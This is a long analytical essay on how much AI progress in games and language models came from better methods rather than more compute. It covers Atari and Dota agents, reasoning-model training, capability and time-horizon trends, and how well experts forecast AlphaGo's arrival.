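With agents limited to 200 million frames of play, the median Atari score rose almost 14-fold from DQN to Muesli. Part of the gain came from more computing, because later agents often used larger networks or trained on the same frames more times.

*Rainbow* (Hessel, Modayil and colleagues, 2017) combined six published improvements to DQN. It is a cleaner test of method because every variant ran on a single graphics processor for about ten days. The combined agent matched DQN's final score after 7 million frames, which took under ten hours. That is a compute-equivalent gain of nearly 30 at DQN's level of play. The gain may have no finite value at the combined agent's own level, since DQN might never reach it however long it trained.

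One of the six improvements has the agent predict the whole range of scores an action might lead to, instead of only the average. Removing it made no visible difference for the first 40 million frames, but after that the agent fell behind, so a laboratory that tested the idea only in short runs would have dropped it.

The largest leap in the table is from Ape-X to R2D2, which raised the median more than fourfold in six months with only 1.6 times as many frames. Both agents spread their practice over hundreds of processor cores, so most of the difference probably came from the method. The size of the jump depends on whether earlier progress is treated as exponential or linear. From DQN to Ape-X, the record doubled about every 15 months, and R2D2 was about two years ahead of that exponential trend. It was more than 12 years ahead of a straight line through the same two scores, enough for a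 "moderate" discontinuity by AI Impacts' definition. Atari scores alone can't settle which scale is better, because they don't show whether going from 400% to 800% is a bigger step than going from 100% to 200%.

MuZero brought tree search to Atari. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, built it from AlphaZero but didn't give it the rules. Its network learns to predict what matters for planning: the reward after each imagined action, the best next action and the eventual score. In Ms. Pac-Man, they replaced its training method with R2D2's and switched off the search. The resulting agent did exactly as well as R2D2, but it learned more slowly than MuZero and ended up much weaker. But extra search during play helped far less in Atari than in Go, and the gains stopped at around 100 simulations per move.

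*Agent57* (Puigdomènech Badia, Piot and colleagues, 2020) introduced the first agent to beat the human tester in all 57 games, although its median score was about the same as R2D2's 18 months earlier. An agent can have a high median and still fail completely at some games. MuZero, for example, scored 27,469% in Beam Rider but did no better than random play in Venture. The hardest games give few clues about what to do. In Montezuma's Revenge an agent may need hundreds of correct actions before it earns its first points, and in Skiing it learns only at the end of a run how much time it lost at missed gates. Agent57 rewards itself for reaching unfamiliar situations. It learns 32 strategies, ranging from heavy exploration to seeking only points, and a controller picks whichever is working best.

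Agent57 passed the tester in 51 games within 5 billion frames, but needed 78 billion for Skiing, the last game. *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (Kapturowski, Campos et al., 2022) introduced MEME, an improved version of Agent57 that passed the tester in every game within 390 million frames. The factor of 200 in the title compares the slowest game for each agent. Across all 57 games, the reduction in frames ranged from 9-fold to 721-fold, with a median of 35-fold.

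*Measuring Progress in Deep Reinforcement Learning Sample Efficiency* (Dorner, 2021) estimated how quickly the amount of practice agents needed was falling. The number of frames needed to match DQN halved about every 11 months. For matching stronger agents, the estimated halving time ranged from 10 to 18 months. There was little progress in 2016 and a burst in 2017, after the idea of predicting a range of scores appeared. Meanwhile, the most ambitious projects increased their practice 450-fold in five years, from 39 days of continuous play per game to almost 48 years.

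The record median doubled about every 12 months when laboratories could use any number of frames, and every 23 months when they kept to 200 million. Dorner infers that roughly half of the progress came from more practice, and the rest from better methods and more computing per frame. This split has the same weakness as the ones for chess, because billions of frames helped only agents that could learn from them, and Dorner doubts that so many frames would have improved DQN at all. The trend lines are also based on few data points.

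Training has since become much faster. *Beyond The Rainbow* (Clark, Towers and colleagues, 2024) added six more improvements to Rainbow, and its agent trains on 200 million frames in under 12 hours on a high-end desktop PC. Faster hardware accounts for some of the twentyfold reduction in training time.

### Learning from two hours of play

A separate test, Atari 100K, allows an agent only 100,000 actions in each of 26 games, which is a little under two hours of play and about as much practice as the human tester had. *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (2021) presented EfficientZero, a version of MuZero that reached a median score of 116%, 2.6 times the previous best. DQN had needed 500 times as much play to reach 96% on the same games. EfficientZero scored lower than the tester in 12 of the 26 games.

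*Bigger, Better, Faster* (Schwarzer, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2023) introduced BBF, an agent that matched EfficientZero without planning. It ran in about six hours on one graphics processor, at most a quarter of EfficientZero's running time. BBF could also use extra compute to play better. Its predecessor stopped improving once its network was more than about twice the standard width, probably because a large network memorizes such a small amount of experience. BBF counters this by repeatedly moving part of its network back toward random values and by penalizing large weights. With these and a few other changes, its scores kept rising until the network was about four times the standard width.

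Beyond that, bigger networks became a problem again. *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale* (Feigenbaum, Krylov and Fox, 2026) compared two ways of making BBF about five times larger, using either a single, much wider network or five ordinary BBF networks that average their estimates. The scores are averages of the middle half of all results. BBF's score is lower here than in the original paper, mainly because it trained with fewer updates per action.

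| Agent | Parameters | Computing time | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBF | 39 million | 1× | 84% |
| One wider network | 210 million | 14× | 72% |
| Five networks | 195 million | 8× | 96% |

On this test, the group of five made a modest gain using eight times as much computing. The wider network did not benefit from extra computing, so its results alone would wrongly suggest that more computing was useless.

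### A learning rule found by computing

People wrote the learning rules for all these agents. *disco rl*, the project page for a *Nature* paper by Oh, Farquhar and colleagues (2025), describes a rule that a computer found. Many agents learn to play games using the current rule, and the system adjusts the rule in the direction that raises their scores. Agents using the resulting rule make predictions that nobody specified in advance, some of them about large rewards that are about to arrive.

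According to *[Paper Notes] Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2026), the first version, Disco57, scored 1,386% on Atari (again an average of the middle half), more than any rule written by people. The researchers had developed it on those same Atari games, so its good results on three unfamiliar tests, including the dungeon game NetHack, are better evidence that it works in general. A second version, developed on a wider variety of games, performed even better. Early results were much weaker. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh and colleagues, 2020) found a rule using only toy problems, and its Atari performance was only "non-trivial".

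Disco57 can be counted as either a new method or a result of scale. Anyone who downloads the rule and trains an agent with it gets better results for the same training compute. But DeepMind needed a large computation to produce the rule, and a larger and more varied one produced a better rule. This computing was used to find a good design, like the millions of test games behind Stockfish, although Stockfish's programmers still think of most of the changes they test. If laboratories can use more computing to find better methods, a forecaster who projects only the compute used in final training runs will miss some of the resulting progress.

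### OpenAI Five

Dota 2 is a game between two teams of five, each trying to destroy the other's base. A match lasts about 45 minutes, and each team sees only the part of the map near its own units. OpenAI's program, OpenAI Five, is the clearest case in video games of success through scale. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes how the program learned through an existing algorithm, proximal policy optimization, which changes the program's strategy in small steps. The program played 80% of its games against its current self and 20% against older versions. Training took ten months and 770 petaflop/s-days of compute (one petaflop/s-day is 10^15 operations per second for a day).

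On April 13, 2019, OpenAI Five beat the world champions, OG, by two games to none. It then won 99.4% of 7,257 games against the public, or 99% excluding the 3,140 games that people abandoned.

Berner and colleagues tracked OpenAI Five's strength with TrueSkill, a rating system similar to Elo. Random play has a rating of 0, and a gap of 8.3 points, equivalent to about 240 in Elo, means that the stronger side wins 80% of games. The rating rose quickly to 200 early in training and then climbed much more slowly. They suspect that the early rise was fast because it is easy to learn to beat bad players. The curve also bends upward at around 600 petaflop/s-days, at about the point where OpenAI moved the agent to a new version of Dota 2 and gave it control of an extra action. The ratings come from games under the final rules, so they understate how well earlier versions played under the rules they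 had learned, and the bend may not reflect a late breakthrough.

The rules of Dota 2 kept changing because its publisher releases updates. OpenAI adopted one only eight days before the match against OG. Restarting training each time would have cost too much, so the team used what it called surgery. It built a new network with the required inputs or size, set the weights so that the network would act just like the old one, and then continued training. The team did this more than twenty times.

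After the match, the team trained a new agent, Rerun, from scratch with the final settings. Rerun used 150 petaflop/s-days of computing, about a fifth as much as the original, and won over 98% of its games against it. The compute-equivalent gain is therefore at least 5, without any new learning algorithm. Rerun needed less computing because it skipped the first run's detours, which the team could identify only by having done that run. The original network, which had been modified during training, had also levelled off below what one trained from scratch could reach.

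In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) list this as a fivefold gain in two months, but warn against comparing such a pace with the slower trends that a whole research field produces over years. They also argue that the largest gains in method usually come before anyone can measure them, in the work that first makes a result possible. They guess that simply scaling up DQN to play Go could have taken 1,000 or more times as much compute as AlphaGo.

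More hardware also made training faster but less efficient. When Berner and colleagues had the agent learn from eight times as many game steps at once, it reached a given early skill level only about 2.5 times sooner, so it used about three times as much computing to get there.

### AlphaStar's league

DeepMind's AlphaStar played StarCraft II, a war game in which each player builds an economy and an army, largely out of the opponent's sight. In 2019 it reached Grandmaster rank with each of the game's three races, placing it above 99.8% of ranked players on the public ladder.

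Self-play in StarCraft can cycle through strategies, as it can in Stratego, because army types beat one another in a circle. DeepMind therefore trained AlphaStar in a league that included, besides the main agents, others trained only to find and exploit weaknesses. In DeepMind's tests, main agents that trained without these exploiters were weaker and easier to exploit. The league was a change in method, but AlphaStar still trained at large scale. Berner and colleagues write that its training matched or slightly exceeded the size of their own for OpenAI Five. AlphaStar also used records of human games, which OpenAI Five did not.

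### Pokémon ladders and other recent agents

Competitive Pokémon is a newer test in which two players choose their moves at the same time, without knowing everything about each other's team. The website Pokémon Showdown keeps public ratings. According to *PokéChamp* (2025), which used a language model to guide search, ordinary search struggles because there are many possible outcomes and each turn has a time limit. A month later, *Human-Level Competitive Pokémon via Scalable Offline Reinforcement Learning with Transformers* (2025) presented an agent that learned from stored battles and did no search. In the older versions of the game, it reached higher ratings than any earlier program was known to have reached. It sometimes made senseless moves late in long battles, especially against unusual teams.

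The agent in *PokaiTrainer* (2026) plays the official tournament format and uses search. It played two runs of 75 matches on the ladder, one with about 3 seconds of computation per decision and one with about 23.

| | 3 seconds | 23 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Matches won on the ladder | 58.7% | 60.0% |
| Final Elo rating | 1376 | 1397 |
| Matches won against the 3-second version | – | 59.6% |

The extra time added about 68 Elo points in direct matches but made little difference on the ladder. Self-testing may have exaggerated this gain too. But each ladder run had only 75 matches, so the margin of error on the difference between the two runs is over 100 points, which is too large to rule out a real gain of 68.

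The difference between these ratings doesn't yet measure progress over time. The 2025 agent played older versions of Pokémon and the 2026 agent played a different format, and each format has its own ladder. The 2025 ratings also use Glicko, a rating system related to Elo.

General-purpose models are still behind specialized agents on Atari. *AtariBench* (2026) tested models that can read images, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, in 30-second stretches of play. Agents trained on a single game each came first in 14 of the 16 games where the two could be compared.

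### How a changed test can look like progress

These results can't form a single Elo history for video games because they share no opponents or rating scale. Even within one game, small changes to a test can affect the results as much as years of research.

Rainbow's results depend heavily on how it is tested. Its median is 223% if each game begins in the normal way after a short random pause, but 153% if it begins from a position that a person had reached. *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* (2019) tested Rainbow under stricter rules. The game sometimes repeated the last button press, the agent got no signal when it lost a life, and it had to choose from every button on the controller. These rules lowered Rainbow's median from 4.2% to 2.6%, measured against human world records instead of the tester's scores. That drop is nearly as large as the difference between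 DQN and Rainbow under the same rules. The low percentages also show that the tester's scores, the usual human standard, are modest.

Programming details also affect scores. *Fast and Data-Efficient Training of Rainbow* (2021) lists two implementations of Rainbow that scored 146% and 231% after the same 200 million frames, while its own tuned version reached 206% with 10 million. How scores are averaged can also change a ranking. Wayfarer, the agent in *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (2026), compares better with DreamerV3 when the average covers all of training instead of the last tenth.

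In games against people, the interface can give a program an advantage unrelated to strategy. OpenAI Five reacted in 217 milliseconds on average, while people typically take about 250 to react to something they see. It received all the visible information as numbers at every step, whereas a person has to click around the map to find it. Its task was also easier because it played with only 17 of the game's 117 characters and because handwritten scripts bought its equipment. A later program that got the same rating with all 117 characters and slower reactions would be a better player, but the rating wouldn't reflect the improvement.

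## Reasoning training in language models

Reinforcement learning, which produced the Atari and Dota agents, has since changed how laboratories train language models. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini, the first "reasoning models". Earlier language models were trained mostly to predict text, while these were also trained with reinforcement learning to solve problems. They offer a case outside games for comparing the effects of new methods and more computing, but the training procedure, the training compute and the computation spent on each question all changed at about the same time.

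### Practice on problems with known answers

In pre-training, a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in an enormous amount of text. Reasoning training comes afterwards. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, OpenAI trained o1 on written examples of reasoning and also improved its reasoning through reinforcement learning.

In a simple version of reinforcement learning for reasoning, the model gets a math problem and writes eight long solutions. A program compares each final answer with the known one and awards 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. If two of the eight are right, the average reward is 0.25, so each right solution scores 0.75 above average and each wrong one 0.25 below. Training makes the tokens in the right solutions more likely and those in the wrong ones less likely, in proportion to these differences. If all eight are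 right or all are wrong, the differences are zero and the model learns nothing, so training needs problems that the model solves only some of the time. For programming problems, the checking program runs the model's code.

Nobody has to grade the individual steps of a solution. Steps such as checking a calculation become more common if solutions that include them reach the right answer more often. After training, the model writes much more before it answers, so it uses more computation per question, just as poker programs used more per decision once they searched during play.

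Every game of Go ends with a winner, and many math and programming problems have an answer that a program can check. An essay has neither, so reasoning training should help less with writing.

### What the new training was worth

Epoch AI estimated how much more pre-training compute GPT-4o, o1's likely predecessor, would have needed to match o1. It fitted an S-shaped curve to the scores of OpenAI's models. Such a curve has the general form

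S(C) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a + b·log C)))

where C is pre-training compute, S is the share of questions answered correctly, and a and b come from the data. On GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, the curve reached o1's score at about 9 times GPT-4o's compute, a compute-equivalent gain of 9. Math tests and other pairs of models also gave gains on the order of 10, but the estimates for Anthropic's Claude models ranged from 1 to 100.

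Extra training compute explains little of this factor of 9. The reasoning models probably took less than 20% more training compute than their predecessors, which leaves a factor of at least 7.5 to other causes.

Longer thinking explains more. Claude 3.7 Sonnet can answer with or without "extended thinking", and Epoch AI compared both modes with the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It assumed that the newer model was simply the older one plus reasoning training. Counted in doublings, training and thinking contributed about equally, so a total gain of 10 would break down like this:

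| | Without extended thinking | With extended thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1 | not measured |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | about 3.2 | about 10 |

Without the missing entry, nobody can tell whether long thinking would also have helped the older model or works only after reasoning training. Hippke and Christiano faced the same kind of gap with old chess engines on new computers. The factor of 3.2 for training also includes some effect of extra computing, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote two to three times as many tokens as its predecessor even with extended thinking off.

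Turning on extended thinking multiplied the number of tokens by another 10 to 20. By the trade-off that Jones measured in Hex, about four times more search would replace 3.2 times more training. Thinking in words therefore had to increase more than search in Hex to replace the same increase in training, if tokens and searched positions are comparable at all.

These estimates become unreliable when scores are near the top of a test, where the curve flattens. Going from 95% to 96% takes about six times as many doublings of compute as going from 50% to 51%, so a small error in a high score can greatly change the estimated gain. Epoch AI also ignored other improvements in method over the same period, which may have made its estimates too low.

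The gains were uneven, as one would expect if they depend on checkable answers. Scores essentially did not improve on about a tenth of the tests that Epoch AI examined, and reasoning models were barely better at writing fiction or guessing where a photo was taken. But scores rose by more than five percentage points on most tests, and reasoning models also did well on one that asks for creative, open-ended answers.

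### Chess before and after

Chess ratings provide a familiar scale for measuring how far the new training carried over to another task. In *LLM CHESS*, Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues (2025) had 44 language models play 30 games each against an opponent that chose legal moves at random. A model could ask to see the board or a list of legal moves, or make a move. It lost if it failed three times in a row to give a valid instruction or used ten turns of conversation without moving.

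| Result | 15 reasoning models | 29 other models |
|---|---|---|
| Won | 45.4% | 0.7% |
| Drew | 30.2% | 24.6% |
| Lost through invalid moves or instructions | 24.4% | 71.9% |
| Lost by checkmate | 0% | 2.8% |

None of the 29 ordinary models scored above 50%. Much of the difference comes from how well models follow the test's instructions rather than how well they choose moves. GPT-4o, one of the best ordinary models, made no fatal errors in following instructions, but it drew 90% of its games. They lasted 195 half-moves on average, close to the limit of 200, because it could seldom checkmate even a random player.

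The best reasoning models then played Dragon 1, a chess engine with adjustable strength. OpenAI's o3, at its low reasoning setting, earned a rating of about 758 on Chess.com's scale, slightly above average for a person and far below a master's 2200. Ordinary models have no rating on this scale because Kolasani and colleagues rated only models that had done well against random play.

The study also compared different amounts of thinking by the same model. It defined a blunder as a move that lowers a player's estimated chance of winning by at least 30 percentage points. GPT-4.1-mini, an ordinary model, blundered on 31.3% of its moves. The reasoning model o4-mini blundered on 11.2% at its low setting and 4.2% at medium. The drop from 11.2% to 4.2% comes from thinking longer, with no further training. Running several copies in parallel helped less. Three copies proposing moves, with another choosing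 among them, did slightly better than o4-mini at medium, but five did slightly worse.

Test conditions mattered as much as some changes in method. When Kolasani and colleagues replaced the picture of the board with FEN, a standard one-line code for a position, o4-mini's score against random play rose from 73% to 95%, a gain of about 340 points by the Elo formula. The change barely affected another model, Grok 3 Mini. Removing the list of legal moves cut Grok 3 Mini's score from 62% to 37% but raised o4-mini's from 73% to 87%. With only 30 games, o4-mini's rise could be chance. Earlier reports that language models played surprisingly well were often based on tests where the model continued a written record of a game, so those results aren't comparable with these.

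The o3 model came out in April 2025, and laboratories have released much stronger models since. Its rating of 758 therefore applies to early reasoning models, not those of late 2026.

### Did progress speed up?

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines the results of many tests into a single scale, on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) describes a similar index for mathematics. It uses the formula

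P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where P is the chance that a model with ability θ answers a question of difficulty b, and a sets how sharply that chance changes. This is the Elo formula with a question in place of the opponent.

According to Epoch AI, the best score on the main index has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, compared with 6 for models without reasoning training. OpenAI's o1, released in full in December 2024, scored 142.7. That was 12.7 points above the best score from before reasoning models, which Claude 3.5 Sonnet had set six months earlier. How many years of progress this represents depends on the earlier rate:

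| Earlier rate | Source of the rate | o1's lead over the trend |
|---|---|---|
| 3 points a year | Best models from March 2023 to June 2024 | 3.7 years |
| 6 points a year | Epoch AI's trend for models without reasoning training | 1.6 years |
| 8 points a year | Epoch AI's estimate for all models before April 2024 | 1.1 years |

The jump with o1 equaled one to four years of progress, similar to the jump from adding a neural network to Stockfish or the Swedish chess jump of 2008. It was much smaller than the AlphaGo Zero jump, which Christiano put at ten years. The index doesn't hold thinking time constant, so part of o1's lead comes from extra computation per question.

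The faster pace of progress after reasoning models arrived mattered more than the initial jump. *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* fitted eight kinds of curve to early data on four measures and checked how well each predicted later results. On three measures, separate straight lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models predicted best, and the line for reasoning models was two to three times as steep. But several smoothly accelerating curves predicted nearly as well, so the data don't prove a sharp break. The fourth measure, WeirdML, showed no acceleration. It allows a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models.

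The timing doesn't fit reasoning training perfectly either. In an earlier analysis, Epoch AI dated the acceleration to April 2024, five months before o1-preview. Progress also seems to have sped up among models without reasoning training. Their best score rose by 3.8 points in the 15 months to June 2024, then by 7.6 in the next eight months, though the margins of error are several points wide. One possible reason is that these models began learning from reasoning models. Epoch AI notes that DeepSeek, a Chinese laboratory, trained its V3 model partly on the output of a reasoning model. Larger training runs may also have helped.

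The index began rising faster again in late 2025, without a comparable change in training method. Its best score rose by 7.6 points in the ten months to October 2025 and by 12.2 in the next eight, reaching 162.5 with Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, examined this period in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published in November 2026. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR estimated that capabilities were advancing at about twice their earlier rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI systems doing AI research. Outsiders can't check this well because Anthropic had METR remove most of the evidence METR found most informative.

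### Longer tasks

METR measures progress by time horizon. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines this as how long a human expert takes to do tasks that an AI system completes successfully half the time. A two-hour horizon describes how hard the tasks are, not how long the system works on them. Most of the tasks involve software.

In January 2026 METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks from 170 to 228 and recalculated how long horizons take to double:

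| Period | Old tasks | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

Both sets of tasks show faster growth in recent years, but changing the tasks altered the estimated pace by about a fifth. GPT-4's estimated time horizon fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6, while GPT-5's rose from 138 minutes to 214.

Some readers of the same data thought the trend had more or less continued. METR described the growth it measured during 2025 as consistent with the historical rate. In August 2025, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time at about 135 days, compared with 210 historically. That is roughly 50% faster, but there were no very large jumps, whereas Greenblatt had thought that much larger reinforcement learning runs might bring eight-hour horizons by then.

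The time-horizon scale may have produced part of the bend. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks that take people 2 minutes are nearly as hard for AI systems as tasks that take 30. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. GPT-4o, from 2024, had a horizon of about 6 minutes, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, had a horizon of about an hour. The best models thus passed through this easier range just when the trend seemed to bend.

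Growth after that stretch gives a fairer comparison. Horizons rose from 121 minutes for o3 in April 2025 to 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 in November, doubling about every 160 days. That is faster than the long-run average but much slower than doubling every 89 days, and the margins of error are wide.

The next result looked faster again. Cotra (2026) estimates in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that, on the old trend, the best horizon would have reached a little under 20 hours by the end of 2026. Claude Opus 4.6 was already at about 12 hours in February. The model's true horizon could be anywhere from 5 to 66 hours, because few of METR's tasks were long enough to test it. METR has measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more. ErnestScribbler's (2026) reanalysis, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that uncertainty about human times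 can shift individual horizons by a factor of 2.3 but changes the doubling time by less than 10%.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's latest update, came out in November. It added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some abilities were still improving exponentially, and the gains remain largest where a program can check the answer. But when METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, its staff judged none of the designs useful, and the models did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments.

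### Gains that appear only at scale

A trend can also change because an existing method gives larger gains as computing grows. Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, a guest article for Epoch AI, compared such scale-dependent methods with scale-independent ones. Josephson's team tested several methods on a small, 165-million-parameter language model. Three scale-independent improvements together gave a compute-equivalent gain of about 3.5. For scale-dependent methods, especially the transformer, Josephson cites gains of 10 to 50 or more.

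The team measured the 3.5 figure in its own work but took the 10 to 50 figure from other studies of larger models. It also tested one scale-dependent method, which saves memory in large models, and found no training gain at the small scale it used.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* measured the transformer's advantage at several scales. Its baseline was the LSTM, an older type of network that processes text one token after another. In small experiments, the transformer was 8 times as efficient at an easy level of performance and 29 times at a harder one. Extending these lines to the training budgets of 2023 gives the following breakdown:

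| Change since 2012 | Compute-equivalent gain at 2023 budgets |
|---|---|
| From LSTM to transformer | 352× |
| Better balance between network size and amount of text | 3.7× |
| Scale-independent improvements | 2.6× |
| Total | about 3,360× |

The gains from the first two changes depend on scale and make up 88% of the total, counted in doublings. The second change resembles Neumann and Gros's finding that AlphaGo Zero's network was too small for its training compute, but language model developers had tended to make their networks too large. At a very small budget, all the improvements together might be worth only about 20×. The 3,360× figure is a long extrapolation because the experiments used networks of at most 29 million parameters.

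Small improvements also overlapped. For a small model, multiplying their separate gains and the transformer's predicted a total gain of 21.7×, but the measured gain was 7.9×. KataGo's improvements had a larger combined effect than their separate gains predicted, about 50× rather than 9×. In both projects, combining the results of tests of single changes would have given the wrong total.

Language models need less training compute each year to reach a given score, but estimates of how much less also vary widely. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three estimates of about 3 to 4 times less each year. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates 60 times by tracking the least compute that any model has needed to reach each level. Its overall estimate depends on subjective weights for the different levels. A small model can also learn from a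 larger one's output, as Ruoss and colleagues' chess network learned from Stockfish, and its training compute doesn't include the compute used for the larger model.

Neither Josephson nor *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* tested reasoning training, so it isn't clear whether its advantage grows with scale. A growing advantage would fit the steep rise of the capabilities index, but rapidly growing budgets could also produce it. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that compute for reasoning training had been growing about tenfold every few months. At that pace it would catch up with the largest training budgets within perhaps a year, and after that it could grow only about fourfold a year.

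If fast-growing budgets were the main cause, progress should have slowed once reasoning training reached that limit. Instead, the index rose faster in the first half of 2026. This doesn't settle the question, because METR reports that AI systems were speeding up research by then. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, thinks reinforcement learning had also made progress easier for a given amount of research effort. Davidson adds that the doubled pace doesn't rule out a reliance on scale-dependent methods, in which case progress might be much slower if training budgets stopped growing.

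## Forecasts before AlphaGo and the dispute over what it showed

AlphaGo's first victory over a professional surprised many people who knew computer Go well. Others had expected something like it, and at least one programmer had predicted almost the right year. These forecasts became part of an argument about whether AI can jump ahead of its past trend, and whether a jump in Go is evidence about AI in general.

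### Three forecasts and the events they named

The best-known pessimist was Rémi Coulom, who wrote the Go program Crazy Stone. In March 2014 it beat Yoda Norimoto, a top professional, after starting with four extra stones. A journalist from *Wired* then asked Coulom when a machine would win without a handicap. "I think maybe ten years," he said, adding that he didn't like to make predictions. *Wired* published the article on May 12, 2014 (American Go E-Journal, *Wired Magazine on “The Mystery of Go”*, 2014), and AlphaGo beat Fan Hui without a handicap about a year and a half later.

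Coulom had some reason for caution. Crazy Stone had already beaten another top professional with four extra stones in 2013, so by that measure it hadn't improved in a year. One of MoGo's developers, interviewed in *2010 Super Computer Go* (Shotwell, 2010), explained that Monte Carlo programs also struggled when a game contained several unfinished fights, because they couldn't identify the most important one. Anders Kierulf, another Go programmer, had been just as cautious as Coulom. On the day DeepMind announced AlphaGo, he wrote in *Google’s AlphaGo Beats Professional Go Player* (Kierulf, 2016) that he had expected such a win to be at least five years away and more likely ten.

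Trend lines sometimes do better than this kind of judgment. In *Review of my 2017 Forecasts*, Brundage (2018) graded his own predictions about AI and found that he had done best on subjects he knew well and where he could extrapolate from numbers. Two years earlier, he had drawn attention to a 2011 forecast by Hiroshi Yamashita, who extended the trend in computer Go and concluded that programs would overtake people in four years. The forecast apparently comes from Peter Shotwell's history of computer Go. Laird (2011), in *Shotwell Updates Computer Coverage, Challenges Kissinger*, reported that Shotwell had just updated that history.

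Michael Bowling, who had developed the program that essentially solved limit hold'em, gave the third forecast. At a conference in 2015, he told Brundage that superhuman Go was at most five years away.

| Forecaster | Year of forecast | Event | Expected | Happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yamashita | 2011 | Programs overtake people | 2015 | March 2016, against Lee Sedol |
| Coulom | 2014 | A program beats a professional without a handicap | about 2024 | October 2015, against Fan Hui |
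| Bowling | 2015 | Superhuman play | 2020 at the latest | March 2016, against Lee Sedol |

Anyone who doubts that a 4–1 win over Lee Sedol proves superhuman play can date superhuman play to January 2017 instead, when AlphaGo Master won 60 online games in a row. Measured against that date, Yamashita's forecast was about two years too early.

Coulom's question concerned an easier event than the other two. On computer-go.info's scale, the weakest professionals are about 6⅓ dan in amateur terms and the strongest about 9 dan. A program improving by one stone a year would take over two and a half years to climb from the bottom of that range to the top, but AlphaGo took five months. Bowling's forecast is hard to compare with the others because he gave an upper limit, which would have been correct whether the win came in 2016 or 2019.

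### Did the trend line beat the experts?

Yamashita's forecast came much closer than Coulom's, but Yamashita was also an expert, so the comparison isn't simply between a trend line and an expert. According to Chessprogramming wiki's *Hiroshi Yamashita*, he wrote the Go program Aya and the shogi program YSS, which won shogi titles. Aya nearly beat Zen at the 2014 tournament that preceded Coulom's match.

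The date that a trend line gives also depends heavily on when someone draws it. *Computers are very good at the game of Go* (2012) lists Zen's rank on the Go server KGS as 1 dan in 2009, 3 dan in 2010, 4 dan in 2011 and 5 dan in 2012. By 2015 the best commercial programs had reached 6 dan, and in 1997 the leading program had been around 6 kyu. If 9 dan represents the best professionals, these ranks give four different forecasts:

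| Period used | Change in rank | Ranks gained per year | Year of reaching 9 dan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009–2011 | 1 dan to 4 dan | 1.5 | 2014 |
| 2009–2012 | 1 dan to 5 dan | 1.3 | 2015 |
| 1997–2015 | 6 kyu to 6 dan | 0.6 | 2020 |
| 2012–2015 | 5 dan to 6 dan | 0.3 | 2024 |

Someone who extended the most recent trend in 2015 would have agreed with Coulom. Brundage acknowledges that progress had slowed and that Yamashita would probably have predicted a later date if he had redone the calculation. But Brundage points out that programs with neural networks made another burst of progress just before DeepMind's announcement.

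Even in 2011, people looking at the same ranks disagreed. In a poll in the forum thread *Computers reach 5d on KGS* (2011), 19 of 30 voters expected a program to hold 6 dan within a year. One poster in the thread called the programs' progress stunning, since Zen had reached 1 dan only about two years before, but still thought better-than-human play was "maybe 10 years" away.

Yamashita's date was also nearly right because of a change of method that his trend didn't include. Monte Carlo programs had not reached 9 dan by 2015, and AlphaGo closed the gap with neural networks and far more hardware. A defender of trend lines can answer that long trends often include changes of method that nobody could have named in advance. Yamashita's trend itself began with such a change, the arrival of Monte Carlo tree search in 2006, which the British Go Association's *History of Go-playing Programs* credits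 with the rapid advance of the next few years. One nearly correct forecast isn't enough to tell whether Yamashita had found a dependable pattern or was lucky.

Brundage's own forecasts are a slightly larger test. He measured them with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability a forecaster gives and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. Brundage scored 0.22 overall. He made three forecasts about Atari scores by extending a graph, and gave them probabilities of 80%, 60% and 60%. All three came true, for a Brier score of (0.2² + 0.4² + 0.4²)/3 = 0.12.

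These forecasts came true largely because laboratories used more computing. Marc Bellemare, an Atari researcher whom Brundage consulted, thought that all three would have failed if agents had been limited to the amount of computing used in earlier papers. The score would have been (0.8² + 0.6² + 0.6²)/3 = 0.45, much worse than guessing. So the graph was useful for predicting the combined result of better methods and more computing, but would have been a poor guide to either alone.

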